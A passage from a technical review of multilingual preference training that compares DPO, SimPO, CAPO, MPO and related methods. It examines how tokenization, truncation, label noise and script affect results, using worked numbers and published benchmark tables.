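The table compares DPO (β = 0.1), which measures the gap relative to the reference model, with SimPO (β = 2), which measures it directly.

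| What stays the same | Tokens per answer | DPO margin | SimPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gap of 12 nats | 100 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Total gap of 12 nats | 300 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| Gap of 0.12 nats per token | 100 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Gap of 0.12 nats per token | 300 | 3.6 | 0.24 |

So neither DPO nor SimPO treats the two tokenizations alike in general. DPO does if the extra tokens add no preference information, and SimPO does if every token carries the same amount.

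Suppose the target γ is 0.5. The 100-token answers reach it when the total gap is 25 nats, but the 300-token answers need 75. The longer pair also moves towards the target more slowly, because SimPO multiplies the gradient on each token's log-probability by β divided by the answer's length. At a total gap of 12 nats, that gradient is 0.0040 in the longer version and 0.0113 in the shorter one. A developer who trains on English and a heavily split language together would therefore require a much larger total gap in the split language while training on it with smaller per-token gradients. The developer could choose a separate γ for each language, or divide by the number of bytes or characters instead of tokens, though dividing by bytes would bring back the difference between one-byte and three-byte scripts.

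SimPO can also give too little weight to pairs that mix languages. To teach a model to reply in the user's language, a developer might pair a Hindi answer, marked as chosen, with an English one that says the same thing. Suppose the Hindi answer has 300 tokens, the English one has 100, and both have a total log-probability of −90. The averages per token are −0.3 and −0.9, so SimPO's margin is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 before training starts. This exceeds the target of 0.5 even though the model assigns both answers the same probability, so the loss gives the pair less weight than it should.

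DPO starts this pair at a margin of zero, as it does every pair, but the difference in token counts can shift the margin during training. Preference training often makes both answers less likely. If every token in both answers loses 0.05 nats of log-probability, the chosen Hindi answer loses 15 nats in total and the rejected English one loses 5. With β = 0.1, the margin falls to −1 because the chosen answer has more tokens. Minimising the loss then counteracts this by making the Hindi answer more likely or the English one less likely. The same drop doesn't change SimPO's margin, because SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, which falls equally for both answers.

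### A token limit cuts off more of a finely split answer

Training software usually has a maximum sequence length, and developers can either shorten or discard answers that exceed it. The limit counts tokens, so it allows fewer words in a language whose words are split into many tokens. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) calculates that the 2,048-token window of TinyLlama, a small open model with an older tokenizer, fits 1,528 words in Latin script, 307 in Devanagari and 91 in the Kannada script of southern India. These figures are the window size divided by the number of tokens per word. They don't measure how well the model performs, but they are enough to show how much text fits within a hard limit.

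Newer tokenizers reduce the problem but don't remove it. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, English takes 1.22 tokens per word, so a 300-word answer takes 366 tokens and fits within a 512-token limit, ignoring the prompt. The median African language takes 2.29 tokens per word, so only the first 224 words of a 300-word answer fit, and in N'Ko only the first 47 fit.

How truncation affects the loss depends on where the answers differ. Suppose both answers begin with the same 60 words on why milk turns sour, then one says to throw the milk away and the other says to boil it. With a limit of 47 words, the truncated answers are identical. Their log-probabilities cancel, so Δ is zero, and their gradients cancel too. The pair's loss stays at 0.693 throughout training, and the model learns nothing from it.

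Truncation causes a worse problem when the two answers begin differently but the reason for the label comes later. The rejected answer might be clear and helpful until its last sentence, which recommends boiling the milk, while the chosen answer is dull but correct throughout. If truncation removes that last sentence, the better of the two remaining texts is labelled "rejected". The annotator judged the full answers correctly, but the label is wrong for the text the model trains on. A truncated answer also lacks its end marker, so it gives the model no training signal about where to stop.

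Discarding long pairs avoids the wrong labels but removes more pairs from languages that the tokenizer splits heavily, mostly those with the longest answers. The share of answers in each language that exceed the limit shows how serious this is in a given dataset. If the share differs much between languages, the simplest remedy is to raise the limit, though this uses more memory and slows training.

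### Are DPO margins smaller in heavily split languages?

Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) argue in *CAPO*, which proposes a multilingual alternative to DPO, that DPO can be biased towards languages with shorter tokenizations. In their example, similar preference pairs get a larger reward margin in English than in Nepali because the tokenizer treats the two languages differently.

A higher token count doesn't explain a smaller DPO margin in Nepali, because DPO never divides by the number of tokens. A higher count leaves the margin unchanged if the total gap stays the same, and enlarges it if the gap per token stays the same. It would shrink the margin in SimPO with a fixed total gap, because SimPO divides by length, and Pokharel and colleagues leave out that division for this reason. In DPO, something else must reduce the total gap in Nepali.

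Nepali pairs may have smaller margins than English pairs for several reasons that are easy to mistake for an effect of the tokenizer, because each would appear alongside high token counts. The model may have seen so little Nepali that a training step changes its Nepali probabilities less. The two Nepali answers may resemble each other more than the English ones do, especially if the same weak translation system produced both. A token limit may also have removed the part where the answers differ.

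A smaller margin wouldn't necessarily put Nepali at a disadvantage either. DPO gives more weight to pairs with smaller margins (0.45 at a margin of 0.2, against 0.27 at 1), so the Nepali pair would get more weight than the English one. Whether the model learns as much from the Nepali pair depends on how much of the language it has already learned.

The claim about English and Nepali is also based on an example rather than a measurement. Pokharel and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on translations from English into eight languages and tested it on several more, but Nepali was in neither group. Even a measured difference between English and Nepali would be hard to attribute to token counts, because the languages also differ in training data, translation quality and much else.

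A fair test would hold the language constant and vary the tokenizer. The models of Altıntaş and colleagues would suit this test because they are publicly available and differ only in their tokenizers. One could take the models that use GPT-2's and GPT-4o's tokenizers, train both with DPO on the same Persian preference pairs, and compare their margins after training on the same number of pairs. The length limit would have to be long enough to keep every answer whole. GPT-2's tokenizer uses about two and a half times as many tokens per Persian word as GPT-4o's. If the model with GPT-2's tokenizer had smaller margins, one would then need to check whether it had been trained on less Persian text before preference training, because both models were trained on the same number of tokens, not the same amount of text.

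## How far do preference-trained models fall behind in non-Latin-script languages?

In a 2026 test of AI agents, the strongest agent solved 83% of tasks in English, 75% in seven other Latin-script languages, and 71% in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. The drop from English to the other Latin-script languages was larger than the further drop to the non-Latin-script ones. The test scored finished products, so preference training is only one of many possible causes of the gap. Researchers who compared one model before and after preference training in 23 languages found that it improved about equally in Latin-script and other languages, which would leave any earlier gap in place.

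### Finished agents in eleven languages

In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested seven agents, which are language models that plan and use software tools, on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. They machine-translated the tasks and app contents of the English test GAIA2 into ten languages. A task counted as solved if at least one of an agent's three attempts passed an automatic check.

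The table averages the published scores of six of the agents over the four kinds of task. The Latin-script languages are Spanish, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian and Turkish.

| Agent | English | Seven Latin-script languages | Chinese | Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 74.7% | 71.4% | 72.6% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 60.5% | 54.1% | 55.9% | 51.4% |
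| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 52.5% | 51.9% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 54.3% | 53.1% | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 62.2% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 41.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 40.4% | 38.1% | 28.3% | 32.2% |

All six agents' scores fell more from English to the other Latin-script languages than from those to Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. The second drop ranged from about 3 points for Kimi to 8 for Qwen3.6 27B, and it varied by language. Claude scored the same in Chinese, German and Italian, and slightly higher in Hindi. Gemini and both Qwen models scored higher in Chinese than in Turkish. The two Qwen models scored much lower in Hindi and Japanese than in Chinese, so "non-Latin" is too broad a category to describe where they perform poorly.

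Counting the best of three attempts overstates how often the agents would succeed for most users, who try only once. On single attempts, Claude averaged 71% in English, 59% in the other Latin-script languages and 54% in the three non-Latin-script languages. It completed 77.5% of Hindi execution tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 30% on all three. In English, these figures were 88% and 69%.

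High token counts also caused the open-weight agents to run out of room. Their normal limit of 131,000 tokens cut off up to 20% of attempts in Chinese, 34% in Japanese and 44% in Hindi. Caciolai and colleagues raised the limit for the attempts that failed for this reason and scored them again, so the table should not include most of that loss, but a developer who keeps the shorter limit would still have it.

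The largest of four Qwen3.5 models, with 397 billion parameters, had the widest gap in points between English and the average of the other ten languages. English led by 12.7 points, compared with 8.1 in the model with 35 billion parameters. But all the scores were low, and the larger model did better in every language. Its Hindi score, for example, was 9.2%, compared with 3.0% for the smaller model. The average for the other ten languages was also closer to English in relative terms, at 60% of the English score rather than 55%.

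### How much of the gap comes from script?

To see why performance was worse in non-Latin-script languages, Caciolai and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to examine Claude Opus 4.7's failures in 939 Chinese, Hindi and Japanese scenarios. Sonnet 5 found script-related failures in 88 of them (9%). Opus 4.7 alone caused the failures in 35 of these, and in the other 53 it mishandled data that used more than one script.

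The most common mistake was to search for a name in only one script, for example in Chinese characters when the tool required Latin letters. In many cases both forms had appeared in the agent's reasoning. The problem is more with handling mixed scripts than with reading a non-Latin one, and it could well be common in practice because real address books and calendars also mix scripts.

The team estimates that such carelessness lowered the score by about 2 points, which it describes as about half the gap to Latin-script languages such as Spanish and Indonesian. That is roughly right for all seven Latin-script languages, which scored 3.5 points higher on average. But Spanish and Indonesian scored 6.5 points higher on average, and 2 points is just under a third of that gap.

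Translation errors explain part of the rest. In a separate analysis of why Claude did worse outside English, the team attributed 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to translation errors and 10% to the automatic check. Translation errors accounted for 48% of the gap in Hindi and 45% in Chinese. These shares are hard to reconcile with the script analysis, in which the team reported no translation problems and considered every scenario solvable.

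If the estimated shares of failures caused by Claude's own mistakes are right, script matters less than the raw scores suggest. Among tasks that Claude solved in English, its own mistakes caused failures in an average of 14.8% of cases in the three non-Latin-script languages and 12.7% in the seven Latin-script ones. Turkish, which uses Latin script, had the highest rate, at 20.9%, and Chinese was level with French. These figures are rough because they are based on only about 15 scenarios per language. The Japanese figure is especially doubtful, because human reviewers confirmed only 15 of 22 automatic verdicts and attributed several failures to translation that the analysis had attributed to Claude.

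Some failures that look like script effects come from grammar. In one task, a user with two American contacts asked Claude to "Delete my contact from the US". In all three English attempts, Claude asked which one to delete. In Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, it never passed, and it deleted both contacts. These languages have no articles and don't require a plural form, so the translated request can refer to one contact or several. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, so a different script can't be the cause.

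The automatic check doesn't seem to be biased against non-Latin scripts. Its agreement with human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.97 in Chinese, 0.96 in Japanese and 0.90 in Hindi, compared with 0.89 in German and Turkish.

These results do not isolate the effect of preference training, because the test did not include versions of the agents from before that training. The gap could have existed already, and preference training could have widened or narrowed it.

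### The same model before and after preference training

Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, did make that comparison. They started with Aya 23 8B, a model that its developers had trained to follow instructions in 23 languages but not on preferences. They built the preference data in three steps:

1. Translate about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages.
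2. For each prompt, have a multilingual model, Command R+, answer in the prompt's language, and have a mainly English model, Command, answer in English. Translate the second answer.
3. Have a reward model pick the better answer.

The reward model rejected the translated answer 91% of the time, so the non-English pairs mostly taught the language model not to write like a machine translation.

Dang and colleagues trained the model with DPO and, separately, with an online method, RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out). DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. RLOO has the model write k new answers to each prompt during training, scores them with the reward model, and compares each score with the average of the others:

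advantage of answer i = R(yᵢ) − average of the other k − 1 rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Dang and colleagues used k = 2. If "No, throw it away." scores 2 and "Yes, boil it first." scores 1, their advantages are +1 and −1. RLOO therefore also learns from a contrast between two answers, but both come from the current model. The size of the score difference also affects the update.

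GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with the original on 200 prompts per language. Comparisons could end in a tie, so the table gives the trained model's lead, its share of wins minus its share of losses. Both methods used 10,000 prompts per language.

| Languages | DPO wins | DPO lead | RLOO wins | RLOO lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 in Latin script | 50.2% | 11.2 | 53.3% | 15.8 |
| 10 in other scripts | 50.3% | 11.3 | 53.5% | 17.2 |
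| English | 57.5% | 26.5 | 53.0% | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 39.5% | −10.5 | 55.5% | 19.0 |
| Turkish | 47.5% | 8.0 | 54.5% | 19.0 |
| Hindi | 57.5% | 25.5 | 62.0% | 36.0 |
| Japanese | 53.0% | 21.5 | 58.5% | 27.5 |
| Arabic | 50.0% | 12.0 | 49.5% | 11.5 |
| Chinese | 45.0% | 3.0 | 50.5% | 11.0 |
| Russian | 46.5% | 1.0 | 51.5% | 9.0 |

On average, script made almost no difference to the gain from preference training. Individual languages differ a lot, but with 200 prompts, chance alone can move a lead by about 13 points in either direction, so Spanish may not have got worse under DPO. Hindi's lead of 36 points under RLOO is too large to dismiss as chance.

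A preference-trained model's lead over its starting model measures how much it improved, not how good its answers are. If Hindi answers start out much worse than English ones and both improve equally, the Hindi answers are still worse. If Hindi improves the most, that may be because it had the most room to improve.

Multiple-choice tests give some idea of how well models perform after preference training. Published scores on a translated version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, cover nine Latin-script languages besides English and five languages in other scripts.

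| Model | English | Nine Latin-script languages | Five others | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 54.6% | 49.8% | 45.3% | 39.7% |
| After DPO | 54.9% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 40.0% |
| After RLOO | 54.0% | 49.5% | 45.3% | 39.8% |

The script gap was 4.5 points before training, 4.4 after DPO and 4.2 after RLOO. It came from earlier stages of training, and preference training barely changed it. Preference training isn't meant to teach facts, so this doesn't show whether a gap in the quality of written answers would also stay the same. The model is also small and dates from 2024, so results may differ for larger or newer models.

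### Preferences learned in one script carry over to others

Dang and colleagues also varied the number of languages in the training data. The table gives the average lead over the starting model across all 23 languages.

| Training data | DPO lead | RLOO lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 prompts in English | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 50,000 prompts in 5 languages | 4.7 | 18.6 |
| 50,000 prompts in 23 languages | 9.9 | 16.0 |
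| 230,000 prompts in 23 languages | 11.2 | 16.4 |

The five languages were English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. Dang and colleagues describe them as a mix of language families and scripts, but all five use the Latin alphabet, which makes the experiment a useful test of transfer between scripts. Ten of the 18 languages missing from the training data use other scripts, and RLOO's average lead across those 18 was 19.4 points. The paper doesn't split this result by script, but the ten probably gained something, because otherwise the other eight would have needed an average lead of about 44 points, more than any language reached in the full runs.

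DPO's gains carried over much less, with a lead of only 3.8 points in the same 18 languages. DPO also kept improving as the data covered more languages, while RLOO did not. A developer who has to use DPO therefore has more reason to collect preference pairs in each language.

DPO transfers well across languages for some goals. *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that DPO on English pairs alone reduced toxic output in 17 languages. Avoiding abuse probably transfers more easily than writing well, because a model can learn to avoid a topic or tone without learning anything new about Hindi grammar.

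### Signs of preference inside the model

Another way to look for a script effect is to check whether a model internally distinguishes good answers from bad ones. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) recorded models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads a text. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell chosen from rejected answers using only these numbers.

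On a multilingual preference dataset, the probes were right 65% to 69% of the time in German, French, Spanish, Italian, Chinese, Russian and Japanese. Accuracy varied by only 4 points, so script probably had little effect among these languages, all of which have plenty of text online.

Amharic did worse in a different test, in which the probes classified the sentiment of tweets in African languages. They scored above 70% in most languages and 84% in Mozambican Portuguese, but only 58% to 60% in Amharic. Galatolo and Beloucif attribute this to Amharic's writing system, but they didn't test that explanation, and the results for Chinese, Russian and Japanese are evidence against it as a general rule. Amharic also has little training text, and most tokenizers split it into many small pieces. Any of these could explain the result, and sentiment results are only weak evidence about preferences.

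Their study found a stronger effect of whose preferences the model had learned. On PRISM, a dataset that records where annotators come from, the activations of untuned models separated chosen answers from rejected ones. The separation was much weaker or absent in the versions that developers had tuned on instructions and preferences. Preference training might therefore disadvantage some users even when the model handles their script well, because it was trained on other people's preferences.

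### Answering in the wrong language

A model can also fail by replying in a language the user didn't ask for, which researchers call language confusion. During preference training, the Arabic-centred model Fanar defaulted to the majority language when the data had too few Arabic pairs.

It isn't obvious why this would happen, since both answers in an ordinary preference pair are in the same language, so the pair neither rewards nor penalises the choice of language. Likelihood displacement is a plausible explanation. When both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers must gain it. If most of the training data is in another language, some of that probability may shift to answers in that language, and a handful of Arabic pairs may be too few to reverse the shift.

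Reward accuracy can't show whether a model answers in the wrong language, because both test answers are in Arabic, but a win rate can if the judge checks the language. Dang and colleagues instructed their judge to do this, listing the correct language as the first requirement of a good answer.

Their results also suggest that unbalanced data doesn't always cause language confusion. After DPO on English pairs alone, the model won 42.9% of comparisons in the other 22 languages and lost 40.9%. If it had often switched to English, it should have lost far more. Their fairly high β of 0.5 may have prevented frequent switching.

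The most direct remedy is to add pairs in the neglected language, including some whose rejected answer is in the wrong language. Researchers have also begun designing training methods, such as TLPO (2026), specifically to address language confusion.

### Has anyone tested noise and script together?

No study seems to vary both label noise and script in the same experiment, for example by flipping 20% of the labels in matching English and Hindi datasets and comparing how much performance drops.

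Galatolo and Beloucif come close, because they study both noisy labels and several scripts. Their proposal is to collect about 500 labelled pairs, train a probe on them, let the probe label 50,000 more, and train the language model on the result. On HH-RLHF the probes matched the original labels only 58% to 62% of the time, so about 40% of the new labels differed. (Since human annotators agree on only about 63% of that dataset, many of the differences may not be errors.)

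A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, trained with DPO on a large number of poor labels, won 32% of comparisons and lost 66% against the same model trained on 50,000 original labels. But it won 47% and lost 29% against one trained on 500 original labels, so a large number of poor labels worked better than a small number of better ones. In a test with a much smaller Qwen3 model, label smoothing (the idea behind conservative DPO) reduced the share of comparisons lost to the model trained on original labels from 63% to 33%. Most of the avoided losses became ties, as wins rose only from 17% to 25%.

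Galatolo and Beloucif used the multilingual dataset only to test the probes, not in these training runs, so their results don't show whether poor labels do more harm in Chinese or Russian than in English.

Dang and colleagues measured how often their reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo in each language, and the average was 87.3%. These measurements could have supported a rough comparison, but they published separate figures for only five languages, all in Latin script. Portuguese had the highest agreement of the five, at 91.0%, but one of the smaller gains from DPO.

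It would be wrong to estimate the combined effect of label noise and script by adding the loss from English label-flipping tests to the script gap from a test of agents. Wrong labels might do more harm in Hindi than in English if the model already separates good and bad Hindi answers less clearly, or less harm if preference training achieves little in Hindi and so there is little to lose.

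## Which methods make preference training robust across languages?

Several methods improve answers in non-Latin-script languages, mostly by using the model's stronger English as a guide. But they weren't tested on data with a known share of flipped labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from resisting noise. Noise corrections developed on English data also have problems with mixed-language data, because the share of wrong labels and the model's ability to spot them can differ between languages.

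### One flip rate for two languages

Suppose a dataset has 800 English pairs with 10% of the labels flipped and 200 Hindi pairs with 30% flipped. The overall flip rate is 14%. A developer who gives this average to rDPO, the loss that cancels out random flips when it has the right rate, gets the wrong correction in both languages. The average rDPO loss in each language is the same as the plain DPO loss at a flip rate of

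(ε_true − ε_assumed) / (1 − 2ε_assumed)

For Hindi this is (0.30 − 0.14) / 0.72, or 0.22, so the model learns as if 22% of the Hindi labels were still flipped. For English it is −0.06, so the method overcorrects slightly. The table shows where the reward margin stops growing on pairs that all careful annotators agree on.

| Language | Plain DPO | rDPO at the 14% average | rDPO at the language's own rate |
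|---|---|---|---|
| English, 10% flipped | 2.20 | No limit, and the push never fades | No limit |
| Hindi, 30% flipped | 0.85 | 1.25 | No limit |

Giving each language its own flip rate corrects the average for both but makes training on Hindi less stable. At a margin of zero, rDPO gives a Hindi pair a weight of 1.25 and an English pair 0.63. A flipped Hindi label therefore distorts training about twice as much as a flipped English one, and there are only 200 Hindi pairs to average out the errors.

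Another option is to use UDPO, which tolerates an overestimated flip rate, and apply the Hindi rate of 30% to the whole dataset. This halves the initial weight of the English pairs, from 0.4 to 0.2. It also exaggerates English majorities, because a loss that assumes 30% flips treats any answer with more than 70% of the labels as unanimously preferred.

Separate rates also have to be estimated. A good estimate takes about 400 relabelled pairs, but this example has only 200 Hindi pairs, so it would take less work to check them all and correct the mistakes.

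### One loss threshold for two languages

Methods that drop or discount high-loss pairs don't need a flip rate, but they do need the model to recognise a wrong label. Suppose that, partway through training on the same 1,000 pairs, the English margins centre on 2 for correct labels and −2 for flipped ones. The model knows much less Hindi, so the Hindi margins centre on 0.1 and −0.1. In both languages, individual margins vary around these centres with a standard deviation of 1. A filter that drops the 200 pairs with the highest losses then removes roughly the following:

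| Language | Correct labels | Correct labels dropped | Wrong labels | Wrong labels dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 720 | 19 | 80 | 79 |
| Hindi | 140 | 68 | 60 | 34 |

The filter works almost perfectly in English but makes the Hindi data less useful. It discards half of the Hindi pairs while lowering the flip rate only from 30% to 27%. By Im and Li's 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule for how many pairs training needs, the original 200 Hindi pairs were equivalent to about 32 clean ones, and the 98 that remain are equivalent to about 22.

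A separate threshold for Hindi doesn't solve this. Dropping the 30% of Hindi pairs with the highest losses would remove 39 correct labels and 21 wrong ones, and the rest would be worth about 27 clean pairs, still fewer than before. It is better to leave the Hindi labels alone until the model can tell good Hindi answers from bad ones. CompassDPO already delays its label correction, but a fixed delay that suits English may be too short for Hindi.

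### Adding a ratio to the loss

CAPO changes the loss itself. Pokharel and colleagues designed it for multilingual data, where they expect more noisy and unclear pairs. It has no reference model. For one pair the loss is

L = −log σ( β [log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)] + α · log π(y_w | x) / log π(y_l | x) )

with β = 0.1 and α = 2. The first part is the gap between the two log-probabilities, and the second is their ratio. Pokharel and colleagues describe the ratio as a measure of confidence that rises when the model clearly prefers the chosen answer.

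A short calculation shows that the printed ratio does the opposite, because log-probabilities are negative.

| Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Gap × β | Ratio | Total inside σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −100 | 5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| −100 | −100 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −100 | −50 | −5 | 2 | −1 |

The ratio is 0.5 when the model strongly prefers the chosen answer and 2 when it strongly prefers the rejected one. Pokharel and colleagues give the same formula in the preprint and the conference version. Their code may invert the ratio, which would match the description. The code is public, so a developer should check which ratio it computes before using the method.

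The printed version can push training in the wrong direction. When the rejected answer's log-probability is above −α/β, which is −20 here, making the chosen answer more likely raises the loss. A short, predictable rejected answer might have a log-probability of −10. For longer answers the direction is right, but the printed version gives little protection against wrong labels. If the better answer has a log-probability of −50 and the worse one has −60, a flipped label pushes on the gap between them about 2.5 times as hard as a correct label, compared with 2.7 times if the ratio is left out.

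The ratio starts near 1 for most pairs, whichever term is the numerator, so it adds about 2 inside σ. The loss on a pair with equal log-probabilities is then 0.13, compared with 0.69 for DPO at the start of training. Much of the difference in loss therefore exists before training begins, although Pokharel and colleagues take CAPO's lower training loss as a sign of better convergence.

The ratio suits multilingual data in one respect: it can stay the same when a tokenizer splits both answers into more tokens. Suppose each answer becomes three times as many tokens. If each token keeps its log-probability, totals of −50 and −60 become −150 and −180, and the ratio is still 0.83. If the totals don't change, the ratio doesn't either. The loss as a whole still depends on the tokenizer, because the β term grows in the first case.

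### How well did CAPO do?

Pokharel and colleagues used a small, unusual training set of 800 preference pairs, 100 for each of eight languages (Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese). Each pair came from an English sentence that a machine had translated and a person had then corrected. The corrected translation was the chosen answer, and the uncorrected machine translation was the rejected one.

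Human corrections are a sensible source of preferences because people have a reason for each change they make. But sometimes they change nothing, as in the German example that Pokharel and colleagues print, where the chosen and rejected translations are identical. A model can't learn a preference from such a pair, whatever loss is used.

Averaged over languages, CAPO's reward accuracy was 16% higher than DPO's, and CAPO had the highest accuracy in every language except English. But the way accuracy was measured favours CAPO. Pokharel and colleagues checked whether the trained model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, without comparing it to a reference model. CAPO trains for this directly, whereas DPO trains the model to widen the gap between the two scores relative to a reference model.

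Scores on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, are more informative about the quality of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo rated the answers to 80 prompts per language on a scale of 1 to 10. French, Spanish and Japanese were not in the training data.

| Language | Untuned Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | SimPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.83 | 8.12 | 6.49 | 8.08 |
| German | 7.43 | 7.01 | 7.25 | 7.07 |
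| Italian | 6.80 | 7.16 | 6.87 | 7.39 |
| French | 7.01 | 6.93 | 6.72 | 7.40 |
| Spanish | 6.73 | 7.07 | 7.72 | 7.09 |
| Chinese | 6.55 | 6.60 | 6.87 | 7.62 |
| Japanese | 6.85 | 6.71 | 6.75 | 7.18 |
| Average | 7.03 | 7.09 | 6.95 | 7.40 |

CAPO's lead over DPO is about 1.0 point in Chinese and 0.5 in Japanese, but averages only 0.15 in the five Latin-script languages. Chinese accounts for nearly half of the overall lead. In German, both methods left the model worse than before training.

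The other tests gave less clear results. When GPT-4o compared summaries of news articles, CAPO won at least 56% of comparisons with DPO in Arabic, Chinese, Spanish and Ukrainian, while DPO won 56% in Vietnamese. With only 50 articles per language, chance can move a win rate by about 14 points either way, so none of these results differs reliably from a tie. On instructions that a program can check, 29% of Japanese answers passed the strict test with CAPO and 23% with DPO, while pass rates in the other three languages differed by 2 points or less.

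Pokharel and colleagues describe CAPO as robust to noisy comparisons, but they didn't test this by flipping labels. Their results suggest CAPO may help in Chinese and Japanese but don't show why.

### Matching the English reward gap

*MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) aims to make a model refuse harmful requests in every language, using its behaviour in English as the standard for the others. The paper defines the reward gap G as the average log-probability per token of the safe answer minus that of the unsafe one. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a gap of 1.58 in English but only 0.04 in Bengali.

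MPO (Multilingual reward gaP Optimization) trains the model to close this difference. For each preference pair and its English version, the main part of the loss is

(β · G_target − G_English)²

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the model, so it stays fixed during training. With β = 1, which Zhao and colleagues used for Llama, the loss is zero when the Bengali and English gaps are equal, and 2.37 when they are 0.04 and 1.58. The Bengali gap has a definite target, unlike the DPO margin on clean labels. A second term keeps the model's internal representations of English prompts close to the original ones, so that its English doesn't deteriorate.

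The training set had 100 prompts in each of seven languages. The model's own English refusal was the chosen answer, and an unsafe answer from PKU-SafeRLHF was the rejected one. Google Translate produced the versions in the other languages. Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests translated by native speakers. The last four columns give the attack success rate, the percentage of requests that did not get a proper refusal.

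| Language | Script | Gap before training | Untuned | DPO | rDPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.58 | 14.6 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 2.2 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 0.60 | 16.8 | 2.5 | 18.7 | 1.9 |
| Chinese | Chinese characters | 0.36 | 20.3 | 3.2 | 14.1 | 1.0 |
| Korean | Hangul | 0.29 | 52.4 | 15.9 | 44.3 | 4.8 |
| Swahili | Latin | 0.05 | 37.8 | 37.1 | 56.8 | 10.8 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 0.04 | 49.5 | 22.9 | 50.8 | 12.4 |
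| Average | | | 31.9 | 14.7 | 33.3 | 6.0 |

MPO beat DPO in every language. Script doesn't explain the pattern, since Swahili uses the Latin alphabet but had nearly the smallest gap before training, while Arabic had the largest outside English. DPO hardly helped in Swahili. The test counts an irrelevant reply as a successful attack, so part of the Swahili figure may reflect poor Swahili rather than compliance with harmful requests. The improvement was smaller for Gemma 2 9B, which started safer. Its average attack success rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8% with MPO and to 10.6% with DPO.

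The rDPO column shows a rare test of a noise-correcting loss in non-Latin scripts, and rDPO did slightly worse than no training. A likely reason is that rDPO corrects for flipped labels, and machine translation flips few of them. Translation can make both answers clumsy, but a refusal still reads as a refusal. If almost no labels are flipped, any assumed flip rate is too high and rDPO overcorrects. Zhao and colleagues tried assumed rates up to 0.5, where the rDPO formula divides by zero.

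MPO avoids the problem of wrong labels in another way, because its loss hardly depends on the labels. If the original English label is wrong and translation copies the error into every language, the two answers are swapped in both the English pair and the translated pair. This reverses the sign of both gaps but doesn't change the square of their difference, so the error does no harm.

This approach then depends on how well the model behaves in English. When Zhao and colleagues used the Bengali gap as the target instead, average attack success was 58.2%, compared with 31.9% for the untuned model. With the Arabic gap, it was 17.0%. A model that ranks two answers wrongly in English will learn to rank them wrongly in Bengali, regardless of the label. This risk is smaller for refusals, which developers have trained thoroughly in English, than for questions on which English and Bengali speakers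 disagree.

Dividing by length was also essential, as attack success after training was 45.1% without it. The DPO version of the gap, which adds up all the tokens and compares the model with its base version, did not reliably indicate safety either. In Llama it was higher for Bengali (32.2) than for English (27.0), although the model was far less safe in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the choice of reference model and the length of unsafe answers. Bengali text also tends to take more tokens, which may have inflated the sum.

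### Comparing answers inside the model

English can also serve as the standard for labelling new pairs. Tran, O’Sullivan and Nguyen (2026), in *LaCoMSA*, rely on earlier findings that the middle layers of a language model represent a text's meaning in much the same way in any language, while the last layers prepare the wording in a particular one. Their method has the model write ten answers to a prompt in English and ten in, say, Russian. It then scores each Russian answer in three steps:

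1. Compare the answer's middle-layer representation with those of the English answers. The average similarity is r.
2. In the last layer, measure how similar the answer is to typical Russian text and subtract its similarity to typical English text. The result is c, which is negative for an answer that has drifted into English.
3. Multiply r by σ(0.5 × (c − r)) to get the final score.

Higher-scoring answers become the chosen answers for DPO, which also has an extra term that keeps them likely.

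The second step matters because the most English-like answer to a Russian prompt is often written in English. Suppose an English reply has r = 0.85 and c = −0.2, and a Russian reply has r = 0.80 and c = 0.2. On similarity alone, the English reply would be chosen. But its final score is 0.32 and the Russian reply's is 0.34, so the Russian reply becomes the chosen answer.

Tran and colleagues tested both versions on Llama 3 8B. With similarity alone, the share of Russian prompts that got a Russian answer fell from 71% to 0.1% after two rounds of training. With the language check, it rose to 84%. The average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in five languages rose from 12.3% to 19.1%.

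In Russian, the only non-Latin-script language in the test, LaCoMSA had a win rate of 14.7%, compared with 18.1% for ICR, an earlier method that uses a model trained on English preferences to judge answers in other languages. In Spanish and French, LaCoMSA beat ICR by at least about 1.5 points.

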